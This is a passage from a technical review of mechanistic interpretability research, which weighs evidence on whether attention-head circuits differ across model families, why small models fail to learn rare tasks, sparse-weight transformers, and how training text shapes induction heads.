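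Finally, the families differ in more than attention. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 60 times as many tokens as were used for Pythia, with a different tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that the comparison cannot fully separate architecture from training, but still considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation for the gap. A simpler one is that part of the gap comes from the measurement, since the ablations remove different things.

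A related claim has the same weakness. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with multi-head latent attention, in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed vector. The model's five induction heads were all in one layer. The paper hypothesizes that the shared vector makes it efficient for these heads to be in the same layer, but five heads in one model could share a layer for other reasons.

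### Four tasks in three models

Xu instead asked whether each family relies on the same type of head. None of the three models is small by this report's definition. All three score the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of IOI prompts. Xu also tested them on the year-comparison and series tasks, and on variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and must name the city of one of them.

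For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend. For example, name movers were the heads that attended most to the right name relative to the wrong one, and S-inhibition heads were those that attended to the wrong name. Xu then removed each group and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the change in percentage points for each task's most important group, or for the task's own heads where that is more informative.

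| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Comparing two years | Heads attending to the starting year, −69 | Same type, −1, but with a smaller logit difference | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next item in a series | Heads selected for attending to the current item, −38 | Same selection, −81 (random heads, −58) | Previous-token heads, −58 |
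| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

The contrast is sharpest for IOI. Removing the previous-token heads nearly eliminated Pythia 1B's performance, but it improved OLMo's accuracy by 6 points and OLMoE's by 26. OLMoE's gain may be partly an artifact of the metric. On about 41% of its prompts, a word other than the two names scored higher than both, and the ablation may have suppressed those words.

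Xu sorts the results into five categories.

| Outcome | What happens when the heads are removed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest loss for that task, at least three times the loss from random heads | Year heads in Pythia 1B |
| Secondary cause | A clear loss, usually at least 10 points and three times the random loss, but another group matters more | S-inhibition heads in Pythia 1B on IOI (−33, random −4) |
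| Correlate | Little or no loss, although the heads show the expected attention pattern | Name movers in Pythia 1B on IOI (+7) |
| Interferer | Performance improves | City heads in Pythia 1B |
| Null | No more loss than from random heads | Current-item heads in OLMoE (−2, random −21) |

The categories are useful because a search based on attention patterns would have found a plausible-looking circuit in all of these cases. However, Xu does not apply the thresholds strictly. Xu lists the name movers in OLMo as secondary causes, although removing them did only 1.8 times as much damage as removing random heads.

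Repeating the random draws also changed some conclusions. For the S-inhibition heads in OLMo, the first random set improved IOI accuracy, so Xu described the margin over random heads as infinite. Over ten draws, the random sets lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, which reduced the margin to 4.8 times. That is still good evidence that the heads matter. The ten-draw test did not cover the previous-token heads, which account for the largest IOI effect and most of the results in OLMoE.

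A rule for selecting attention heads can work in one model family and fail in another, as Xu's variable-binding experiments show. Pythia 1B named the right city on 49% of prompts. When Xu removed the five heads that, by this rule, seemed to look up the city, accuracy rose to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and their output had apparently interfered with the task. With sinks excluded, the same rule selected five heads whose removal lowered accuracy by 16 points. But in OLMo, where 78% of all heads are sinks, removing the heads selected after this exclusion had no effect, and three of the excluded heads turned out to support the task. Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time to see which help and which interfere.

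### Different circuits or different weak points

Xu takes the grid as evidence that the three models implement the same tasks through different mechanisms. OLMo and OLMoE both rely mainly on previous-token heads for variable binding, with losses of 32 and 38 points, which is an exception to Xu's claim that no two of the 12 cells have the same main type of head with a similar effect.

The models may also differ less on IOI than they appear to. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers are successive steps in one circuit. If all three of Xu's models had that circuit but with backups at different steps, removing one type of head would do the most damage where the backup was weakest, and each model would seem to depend on a different type. Removing previous-token heads did no harm in OLMo, but that doesn't rule out a shared circuit, since GPT-2 small can also detect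 a repeated name through duplicate-token heads, which Xu did not test.

The labels are another source of doubt. Wang and colleagues called a head a name mover only after checking that it copies names. Xu's score is a ratio of attention to the two names, so a head that barely attends to either can still rank high. Xu labels heads as S-inhibition heads if they attend to the wrong name from the end of the sentence, but copy-suppression heads do this too. These labeling problems may explain why Xu classes the name movers in Pythia 1B as mere correlates, while Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppression heads together performed most of the final step in Pythia models of this size.

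Removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together makes the disagreement smaller. In Pythia 1B, doing so reduced IOI accuracy to 38% and the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The late heads evidently matter a lot, even though removing the name movers alone did no harm.

Each model also comes from a single training run. Xu earlier compared six copies of a 51-million-parameter model and found that the important heads were in different layers in different copies. Some of the variation between families may therefore also appear between two runs of the same recipe.

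### Which text OLMo learned from

Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on top of previous-token heads, because OLMoE depended mainly on these heads in three of the four tasks. The evidence from one of the three, the year task, is very weak. Removing OLMoE's eight previous-token heads lowered its score by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 for removing the five year heads, but the year heads had a slightly larger effect on the logit difference. Xu presents the proposal as a starting hypothesis to test on other mixture-of-experts models.

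The argument that architecture is responsible depends on comparing OLMoE with OLMo 1B, which has no separate experts. Xu lists DCLM, a filtered web corpus, as the training data for both, which would make architecture the main difference between them. But the *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes the model's data as based on a version of Dolma, Ai2's own corpus. Ai2's download page for the model, *OLMo-1B-0724-hf*, also has a Dolma tag.

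If Xu is right about OLMoE's data, the two models differ in both design and corpus, so the comparison cannot show that the mixture-of-experts design causes the reliance on previous-token heads. The same problem affects Xu's explanation of why attention sinks appeared at different times in the two models, and the claim that DCLM produces about 20 percentage points more sinks than the Pile does.

### Evidence from other families

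Almost all wider comparisons use larger models. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" They swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, then copied one attention head's output at a time from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, one head in layer 24 restored 37% of the gap between the two answers, another restored 20%, and the next best 7%.

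In a plot of the residual stream along its two main directions of variation, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed together before layer 24 and formed separate groups after it, so these heads seem to write the answer instead of passing on one that already exists. Adding or subtracting the direction each head writes shifted the model's preference steadily and often reversed it. The three other Qwen models, two of them from the newer Qwen3 family, had the same structure, with one or two key heads in a middle or late layer.

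The pattern was different in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, where the two kinds of prompt began to separate before the layer with the most important head. They had begun to separate by layer 13 in Llama, whose most important head is in layer 15, and by layer 18 in Gemma, whose most important head is in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over many heads. Their scores for Llama don't support this very well, because its top head restored 23% of the gap and the next best 9%, a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5-7B (22% and 13%). Llama and Gemma were also the two largest models and the only two listed as instruction-tuned, so the contrast may not be due to model family alone.

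Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention. If Bhardia and colleagues are right that the computation is spread out in these models, grouped-query attention does not reliably concentrate a task. They also found that heads in one group can contribute quite differently, since two heads in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B that share keys and values restored 22% and 9% of the gap. Removing whole groups, as Venkatesh did, cannot reveal such differences.

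Seth and colleagues covered more families with a single method, using EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI and year comparison in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Microsoft's 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2. Only GPT-2 small has fewer than a billion parameters. When the rest of the model was patched toward its corrupted values, every circuit recovered at least 91% of the behaviour. Repeated searches on the same model gave circuits with a Jaccard overlap of 0.80 to 0.92.

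These figures are less impressive than they seem, because each circuit kept about 70% of the model's heads and MLP layers. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.54. The study also did not compare the circuits across families, so it shows that one search method works on all six models, not that they contain the same circuit.

A stricter test, which set everything outside the circuit to zero, did separate the models. On IOI, the circuit kept 24% of the behaviour in Gemma-2-2B, 35% in Llama-3.2-1B, 54% in Pythia-1.4B, 80% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and all of it in Phi-2. The type of attention does not explain this order, since Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention and fall on either side of Pythia.

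*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports structural similarity between model families, but it gives two different ranges for that similarity and leaves attention heads out of its circuits.

### Shared parts and family differences

The evidence that model families share mechanisms is strongest for simple components. Induction heads and successor heads both occur in several families, and successor heads occur even in very small models. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also use similar steps for IOI, which extends the evidence to a whole circuit, but only for one task and two families. Copying, detecting repetition and continuing a series probably help any model predict English text, which may explain why different training runs produce similar components.

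The evidence for family-specific mechanisms is mainly that models differ in how much they depend on each part. Xu's IOI results show that an ablation that ruins one model's performance can leave another's intact, so a circuit found in Pythia may not be equally important in OLMo. These results do not show that the two models use different algorithms. The evidence is especially weak for small models. Venkatesh's ablations show that Qwen2.5-0.5B depends on a group of heads in its last layer for IOI, but they do not show what those heads do, so the heads could be ordinary name movers.

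A better comparison would also measure how much circuits vary within a family:

family difference = average distance between models from different families − average distance between reruns of the same model

The distance between two circuits could be the difference in how much accuracy each type of head accounts for. The nine extra copies of Pythia-160M that van der Wal and colleagues trained would provide a measure of this distance between copies of the same model. If the copies' IOI circuits differ from one another as much as OLMo's differs from Pythia's, there is no family effect to explain.

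### A training run that would separate the causes

To learn whether attention design or training text is responsible, researchers would have to train matched models and vary one thing at a time. A reasonable design would use models of about 400 million parameters, with either standard or grouped-query attention, trained on either the Pile or a filtered web corpus. With three random seeds for each of the four combinations, that makes 12 runs. If C is the number of query heads whose removal causes 80% damage, then

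attention effect = ½ × [ C(standard, Pile) − C(grouped, Pile) + C(standard, web) − C(grouped, web) ]

corpus effect = ½ × [ C(standard, Pile) − C(standard, web) + C(grouped, Pile) − C(grouped, web) ]

If grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, the attention effect should be positive, appear with both corpora, and be larger than the differences between seeds. If the pretraining text is responsible, the corpus effect should account for most of the difference. Attention might also matter with only one of the corpora, which the averages would hide, so researchers should report all four values of C.

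All 12 models should have the same tokenizer, number of training tokens and learning-rate schedule. Grouped-query attention uses fewer weights, so models with it would need slightly wider MLP layers to keep the total equal. Researchers should remove single query heads in every model, then groups of equal size, and compare each result with the effect of removing random heads from the same layer. Before counting heads, they should check that every model does the task well.

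An experiment that starts from an existing model would need less compute. Ainslie and colleagues developed a way to convert a trained model from standard attention to grouped-query attention through further training. Researchers could convert Pythia-410M, give an unconverted copy the same further training, and see whether the IOI circuit becomes more concentrated only in the converted model. This would show whether sharing keys and values reorganises an existing circuit. It would not show which circuit would form from random weights, because both copies would start with Pythia's circuits.

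## Experiments that add a task or a sparsity constraint to training

Some existing controlled experiments add a targeted training signal, such as examples of an invented task or a limit on how many weights can be nonzero. They cannot show that a circuit forms through ordinary training, because the experimenter supplied the reason for it to form, but they can show what ordinary text would have to provide. The most informative runs concern how often a task appears in the text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that a small model may never learn some rare tasks, however much text it is trained on.

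### Why unlimited data may not be enough

In the loss law, extra text reduces only the data penalty, so a small model trained on unlimited text still has the full size penalty, A/N^α. A large enough model can reach a lower loss after a finite amount of training.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much larger the other model has to be. If compute is proportional to N × D and a developer divides it between size and data in the best way, the loss above the floor L0 is

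(1 + α/β) · A/N^α

which is 1 + α/β times what the same model would reach with unlimited data. A smaller model can never catch up if the larger one has more than (1 + α/β)^(1/α) times as many parameters. With the exponents that Huang and colleagues quote, α = 0.46 and β = 0.51, this ratio is about 4. A model with 300 million parameters could in principle match one with a billion by training for long enough, but not one with two billion.

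Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by giving the two loss curves different exponents, 0.34 for the best use of limited compute and 0.46 for unlimited data. The formula implies the same exponent for both, but the conclusion still follows. A bigger weakness is that the conclusion is practically built into the formula, which researchers fit to finite training runs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law may not hold in the limit, and they use the argument only as motivation. The argument also does not identify what the small model fails to learn.

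### Which features a small network keeps

One analysis uses a linear network that learns a mixture of tasks and is simple enough to solve exactly. The network compresses a long list of random numbers into a shorter list, whose length is the network's width. A separate output layer for each task then computes the answer from the shorter list. Each answer depends on certain directions in the input, called the task's features, and no two tasks share a feature. A feature's strength, λ, is how much keeping that feature reduces the network's loss on its task.

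How much a feature matters for the whole mixture also depends on how often its task appears. If the task makes up a share π of the training examples, the feature's utility is

u = π · λ

A network of width n minimizes total loss by keeping the n features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to. Its remaining loss on a task is the sum of the strengths of the features it did not keep.

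Suppose two tasks each have features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The table gives the utilities for two mixtures.

| Feature | Strength | Common task, 95% | Rare task, 5% | Common task, 88% | Rare task, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.880 | 0.120 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.238 | 0.013 | 0.220 | 0.030 |
| Third | 1/9 | 0.106 | 0.006 | 0.098 | 0.013 |
| Fourth | 1/16 | 0.059 | 0.003 | 0.055 | 0.008 |
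| Fifth | 1/25 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.005 |

When the rare task's share is 5%, its first feature has a utility of 0.05 and ranks fifth, behind four features of the common task, so a network of width four learns none of the rare task. When the share is 12%, the same feature ranks third, and the network learns it instead of the common task's fourth feature. This removes 61% of the loss on the rare task, while the remaining loss on the common task rises from 13% to 17% of its starting value.

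The switch happens at a share of 1/17, or about 5.9%. With these strengths, the rare task gets its first feature once the width exceeds √((1 − π)/π), where π is its share. A share of 1% requires a width of 10, and a share of 0.1% requires 32.

The width-four network is large enough to learn four of the rare task's features if it trains on that task alone. It doesn't learn them from the mixture because the common task's features reduce the total loss more, and further training on the same mixture doesn't change that ranking. Complexity matters as well as frequency. The network can learn a rarer task with a few strong features instead of a more common task whose strength is spread over many weak ones.

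Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks. The loss on each task closely matched the prediction, even for a task that made up only 0.25% of the examples. In a simpler version with one feature per task, a network of width n learned almost exactly the n most frequent tasks. Tasks it had not learned after 100,000 training steps had still not improved after a million.

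### Forgetting between examples

The ranking describes where training ends up. Huang and colleagues explain how it gets there through interference, in which updates for one task undo what the network has learned about another. Common tasks change the shared weights only to the extent that they still have loss to remove:

size of the common tasks' gradient ≤ 2 · √(u_max · δ)

Here u_max is the highest utility among the common tasks' features, and δ is the remaining loss on those tasks, weighted by task frequency. In a wide network, δ becomes small and the common tasks no longer disturb the weights much. δ stays large in a narrow network because there is never room for all the useful features of the common tasks.

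The simplest case is a network with a single hidden unit and two tasks. The unit mostly follows the common task. One rare example turns it slightly toward the rare task, by an angle θ, and each common example then turns it back. After G common examples, the angle is

θ(G) ≈ θ · e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 common examples in between, only 14% of the change remains when the next rare example arrives. The network keeps learning and forgetting the same thing. With two units, one can specialise in each task.

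Huang and colleagues tested whether the ranking was the whole explanation by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps, then inserting a cluster of examples large enough to keep its overall frequency the same. Longer gaps weakened learning of the rare task at every width, but far more in narrow networks, which lost nearly all they had learned of it between clusters. Wide networks kept part of each gain and added to it. The ranking alone would not make the timing of examples matter, so these results are good evidence for interference, at least in the linear network.

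### Adding two invented tasks to OLMo's training

Huang and colleagues then trained transformers of five sizes on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma with the OLMo recipe. The models are larger than their names indicate, and three of the five have fewer than a billion parameters.

| Name | Actual parameters | Residual stream width | Tokens per parameter at 210 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 30,000 |
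| 20M | 28.8 million | 192 | 7,300 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 560 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 160 |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 45 |

They needed tasks that the text could not already have taught, so they picked 100 random words or word fragments from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, and the model must predict one of two label tokens depending on whether the first number is smaller than the second. In modular addition, it must predict the token whose number is the sum of the two, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 99. Each task has 10,000 pairs, half of them reserved for testing, so a model can answer the test pairs only by learning something about the hidden numbers.

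The examples replaced the first few tokens of some training sequences, at rates from about 1,000 per batch down to one every ten batches. With OLMo's standard settings, a batch is about 4.2 million tokens. One example per batch adds up to 50,000 examples over the full run, or about ten for each training pair. At the lowest rate, each pair would appear about once.

| Task | Frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|
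| Comparison | 10 to 100 per batch | Models of all sizes had about the same task loss when their general language-modelling loss was the same |
| Comparison | 1 per batch | Task loss levelled off in one small model after another, while larger models kept improving |
| Modular addition | Higher end of the range | Only the larger models learned to answer unseen pairs |

Despite the result in the first row, the small models do not end up as good at the task as the large ones. Their general loss never gets as low, so they stop earlier on the shared curve. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* reports that, in the final results for both tasks, successes appear almost exclusively in larger models at higher frequencies.

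The second row is the better evidence for the theory. At one example per batch, further training still reduced the small models' general loss but no longer improved their performance on comparison. Larger models also did better for the same amount of compute. A shortage of text is unlikely to explain the plateau, because the smallest model had already trained on about 30,000 tokens per parameter. The larger models grokked modular addition, meaning they first memorised the training pairs and only later, quite abruptly, began to answer new ones.

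The invented tasks were not unusually rare compared with natural ones. Huang and colleagues estimated how often Dolma contains two similar natural tasks: predicting a larger number after "it has increased from 20 to" and adding two numbers below 100. The models learned the natural and invented tasks roughly in order of frequency. In OLMo, the final loss was higher when 100 comparison examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch, but short gaps made almost no difference.

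The learning rate may be a confound, since all five models started at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Developers usually give very small models a higher rate, so this one may have suited the larger models better. Repeating the experiment with the learning rate tuned for each size would show whether the small models still plateau.

### Evidence from inside the models

Good accuracy on unseen pairs suggests that a model has learned the hidden order of the tokens, but Huang and colleagues also looked for that order directly. In models that had learned the comparison task, they searched the residual stream for the part that carries a token's number and found a single direction after the first layer. When they replaced a token's value along this direction with another token's, the answer changed as it should 96% of the time, which is causal evidence that the models use an internal number line.

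For modular addition, they looked for Fourier modes, wave patterns that place the numbers around a circle so that adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles. Networks trained only on modular addition are known to use such patterns. In both tasks, these features appeared sooner in larger models and at higher frequencies, and tended to appear in the models that did well on unseen pairs.

This part of the evidence for the limit on small models is weaker than it seems. The experiment that varied model size used ten comparison examples per batch, and at that frequency size mainly affected how fast the models learned. The count of Fourier modes also sums the modes across all layers, and the smallest model has eight layers while the others have 16.

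Huang and colleagues measured gradients to try to show interference directly. They chose the neurons in the first MLP layer that the comparison task affects most and calculated the weight change that would best improve the task. They then measured the cosine similarity between this change and the updates from ordinary text, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average was 0.10 in the 20M model, with a spread of 0.09, and practically zero in the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02.

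Ordinary text therefore moved the small model much more along the direction that matters for the task. But the small model's average similarity was positive, and an update that undid the task would have a negative similarity. The figures show that the model's task signal was mixed with a lot of unrelated movement, not that ordinary text steadily erased it. Any two directions are also more likely to overlap by chance in a narrower network, although this may be a large part of why width helps. The experiments with clustered examples are more direct evidence of forgetting.

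### How far the linear theory carries over

The OLMo runs support the theory's general pattern, in which models learn frequent tasks first and small models miss more of the rare ones. The runs do not test the exact rule, because Huang and colleagues did not measure the utilities of features in ordinary text and so could not predict the frequency at which a given OLMo model would start to fail.

The rule can't hold exactly in a transformer. The linear network can keep only as many features as its width, while a transformer can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap (superposition). Overlapping features can still interfere with one another, so they would compete, but without a fixed limit on their number. A transformer also has attention, which the linear network lacks, and must infer the task from the text.

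The theory also assumes that tasks have nothing in common. The invented tasks nearly meet this condition because the hidden numbers have no other use in the corpus. Natural tasks, however, often share parts. For example, GPT-2 medium uses most of the same heads for IOI and Colored Objects. A rare task built from common parts should therefore be easier for a small model than its frequency suggests. The theory is most useful for tasks that need a part no other task uses.

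For models trained without added tasks, the theory fits Tigges and colleagues' suggestion that Pythia models of different sizes learned IOI and year comparison at about the same time because of how often those tasks occur in the training data. Multi-step calculations are rarer and more complex, so training may allocate little of a small model's capacity to them, even though the model could learn them from a different corpus.

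Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency could be more efficient than enlarging the model, which The Decoder also presents as the practical lesson. Ten comparison examples per batch, about 0.001% of its tokens, were enough to avoid the plateau that appeared with one per batch. A better corpus could therefore help a small model by making the right tasks more common, even if the documents are no better written. But the added examples in these runs all followed one rigid format, while reasoning involves many kinds of problem. In the two-task example above, the common task also got worse as the rare one improved.

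### Teaching small models to write database queries

Fine-tuning on a single task removes most of this competition, because nearly all the new training data is for that task. Harrasse, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *TinySQL* to study a harder task than those in most circuit research. Given a question and a description of a database table, the model must write a query in SQL, a standard database language. For example, "Show me the salary from employees" becomes "SELECT salary FROM employees". The dataset has five levels, which add sorting, counting, filtering and combining tables, and 100,000 examples for each variant.

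Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a two-layer, 33-million-parameter model pretrained on simple stories. The smallest model reproduced more than 85% of the third-level queries exactly, even when the questions used synonyms for the names in the table. The two larger models exceeded 98% on most of their tests.

In the easiest version of the dataset, the question used exactly the same column names as the table, and the smallest model copied them from the question without using the table. Harrasse and colleagues therefore switched to the synonym versions for their circuit searches. The shortcut shows that a training signal can produce the intended behaviour without the intended mechanism, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

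The researchers searched for circuits with edge attribution patching, then removed every attention head except those connected to edges that the search found consistently. In the 33-million-parameter model, 14 to 19 of the 32 heads, with all the MLP layers left in place, were enough to recover 75% to 98% of the accuracy. The same method recovered only 5% to 10% in the two larger models, because the highest-scoring edges mostly involved MLP layers and connected to few heads. Performance improved when the researchers kept every head in any layer that had an important one, but in one Qwen model this meant keeping all the heads in 14 of the 24 layers.

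TinySQL shows that a model with 33 million parameters has enough capacity for a structured task that requires a whole sequence of correct tokens, but not that ordinary pretraining would teach the task. A corpus of simple stories almost certainly would not. Qwen and Llama were probably pretrained on some SQL, so it is unclear how much of the mechanism existed before fine-tuning. Searching for it in the models before fine-tuning would help answer this. The poor recovery in the larger models also shows that a strong training signal does not necessarily produce a circuit that researchers can isolate.

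### Training with most weights at zero

The other added signal constrains the network itself and teaches no task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI with most weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited how many internal values could be nonzero at once. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one piece of information over many neurons.

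The training text was Python code that larger OpenAI models had generated, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still gave good answers with all the others fixed at their average values. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, which here are individual nonzero weights, not whole routes between attention heads.

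At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense one. Removing a circuit from the sparse model also severely damaged performance on that circuit's task. Part of the size gap may come from how the researchers counted. Their search removes neurons and channels but not individual weights. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection between the remaining parts is nonzero and is therefore counted, even if it does nothing useful.

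Researchers can trace how these circuits perform their tasks. The circuit for quotation marks, for example, has 12 nodes and nine edges. An early MLP layer produces one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model omit the second bracket, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make it add a second bracket where only one was needed. The complete model made both errors. Predicting failures on new inputs is a harder test than recovering accuracy on familiar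 ones, and researchers have not applied it to most circuits in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but increases the pretraining loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and a lower loss, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

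Without such a limit, a dense model such as Pythia may use a similar algorithm spread over many more connections. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

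These tests suggest that the dense model represents the same information in a form that affects its output. Gao and colleagues trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so the tests are not independent evidence that dense models learn the same circuit. A sparse circuit is best used as a hypothesis about a dense model, which researchers can test by intervening on the dense model directly.

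## Evidence linking training text to circuits

The experiments with invented tasks show that text can produce a circuit when an experimenter writes the examples. Data attribution works backward from something a training run has already produced, such as an attention head or an answer, and estimates which documents contributed most to it. Combined with retraining, it has given good evidence that certain kinds of ordinary text help induction heads form in small models. The evidence on reasoning comes almost entirely from much larger models.

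### Influence functions

Measuring a document's contribution directly means removing it, training the model again and comparing the results. Doing this for each of millions of documents would take millions of training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use a single trained model to estimate how removing a document would change the results.

Suppose that a document z counts slightly more in training, by a small weight ε. The model's weights θ then settle at a slightly different point. At the old point, the average loss was at a minimum, so its gradient was zero. When the weights move by Δθ, that gradient changes by about H · Δθ, where H (the Hessian) describes how the loss curves in each direction. At the new minimum, this change has to cancel the pull of the extra document:

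H · Δθ + ε · ∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the loss on the document. The remaining step is to work out how the movement changes some measure f, such as the probability of an answer or the strength of a head:

influence of z on f = ∇f · Δθ / ε = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

A positive value means that giving the document more weight in training would raise f. Suppose a model has a single parameter, H is 2, the document's gradient is −0.4 and the gradient of f is 3. Increasing the document's weight by ε raises the parameter by 0.2ε, which raises f by 0.6ε, so the influence is 0.6.

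In a real network, H is far too large to compute. A single head in Pythia's 14-million-parameter model has 8,192 query and key weights, and the Hessian for those weights alone would have about 67 million entries. Researchers instead approximate H with EK-FAC, which builds it from two much smaller tables, one for the inputs to those weights and one for the gradients at their outputs. For this head, the tables measure 128 by 128 and 64 by 64.

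The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, but a network in its first few thousand training steps is far from one. An influence ranking from that period is therefore best treated as a prediction to be tested by retraining.

### Text that builds an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied influence functions to single attention heads, using only each head's own weights and choosing f to measure what the head does. For an induction head, f is the amount by which the head's output raises the logit of the correct next token in repeated blocks of random tokens. They scored every training sample from the period in which the head forms, between 0.8 and 1.2 million samples per model.

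They then retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, using the official settings. In some runs they deleted the highest-ranked samples by ignoring their gradients, and in others they inserted extra copies. The deletions covered just under 10% of the samples in the formation period, which is less than 0.1% of a full Pythia run. The insertions were about the same size, except in the 160-million-parameter model, where they came to 12%.

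Deleting these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. All the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, so the warm-up period cannot explain the differences. The text itself evidently affects when these heads form.

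The highest-ranked samples were mostly repetitive: XML files full of encoded data, LaTeX, program code, database records, and a string that repeats "Aczg". This makes sense, since copying helps predict such text. But repetition of short phrases does not seem to be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also inserted samples that matched the top-ranked ones in repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and subject area, and these had a smaller effect.

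In the 14-million-parameter model, samples chosen for one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others, so the text seems to support the induction mechanism in general rather than one particular head. Results were less predictable in the 160-million-parameter model, where one head's induction score fell by 0.26 under the intervention while others rose. This resembles how functions shift from one head to another in Pythia-160M during ordinary training.

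### Pace and outcome

The runs with deleted samples and those with duplicated samples eventually reached similar head scores, so in these experiments the data changed how fast the heads formed more than how strong they became. Helpful samples were spread evenly through the period, with no sudden influx before the heads appeared, and helpful samples from earlier or later steps also worked. Induction scores still rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples. They conclude that much ordinary text weakly promotes induction heads, and that the most repetitive text promotes them more strongly.

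These experiments changed the text only around the time the heads form. They do not show what would happen if a whole corpus lacked repetitive text, which would be harder to make up for than a temporary shortage.

In-context learning improved when induction heads formed faster and weakened when they formed more slowly. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations, but the experiment changed the training text rather than the heads themselves. Repetitive text could also train other components to use distant context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders.

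They also tried to create helpful training text. A large language model extracted about 900 patterns from the 14-million-parameter model's top 2,000 samples and wrote programs to generate new examples. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in all four models by the end of the test period, for example from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Synthetic text based on the 160-million-parameter model's own patterns raised that model's score by less than 3%.

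In three of Chen and colleagues' models, loss on Wikipedia text and recall of facts stayed about the same as in normal training. They present this as reassurance that the extra text does no harm, but it also means that the faster heads brought no wider benefit that they could measure, and they did not test reasoning.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) controlled the amount of repetition in the text throughout training. Most of their models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and were trained on a billion tokens. In one experiment with web text, they varied the share of passages that contained a repeated bigram (a pair of adjacent tokens). With more repetition, induction heads developed faster once they had started to form, and were stronger at the end of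 training. At the lowest share, 30%, no induction head formed.

The researchers found no significant effect on when the heads started to form. However, the correlation was −0.64 and they compared only a few settings, so the result does not rule out an effect.

For finer control, they generated text from the bigram statistics of a web corpus and varied two quantities:

frequency = share of tokens that complete the pattern A B … A

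reliability = share of those cases in which B comes next

Neither the frequency of the pattern nor its reliability is enough alone. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens completed the pattern and B followed 90% of the time. With the two figures reversed, copying B would rarely have predicted the next token, and the heads did not form, even though both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs.

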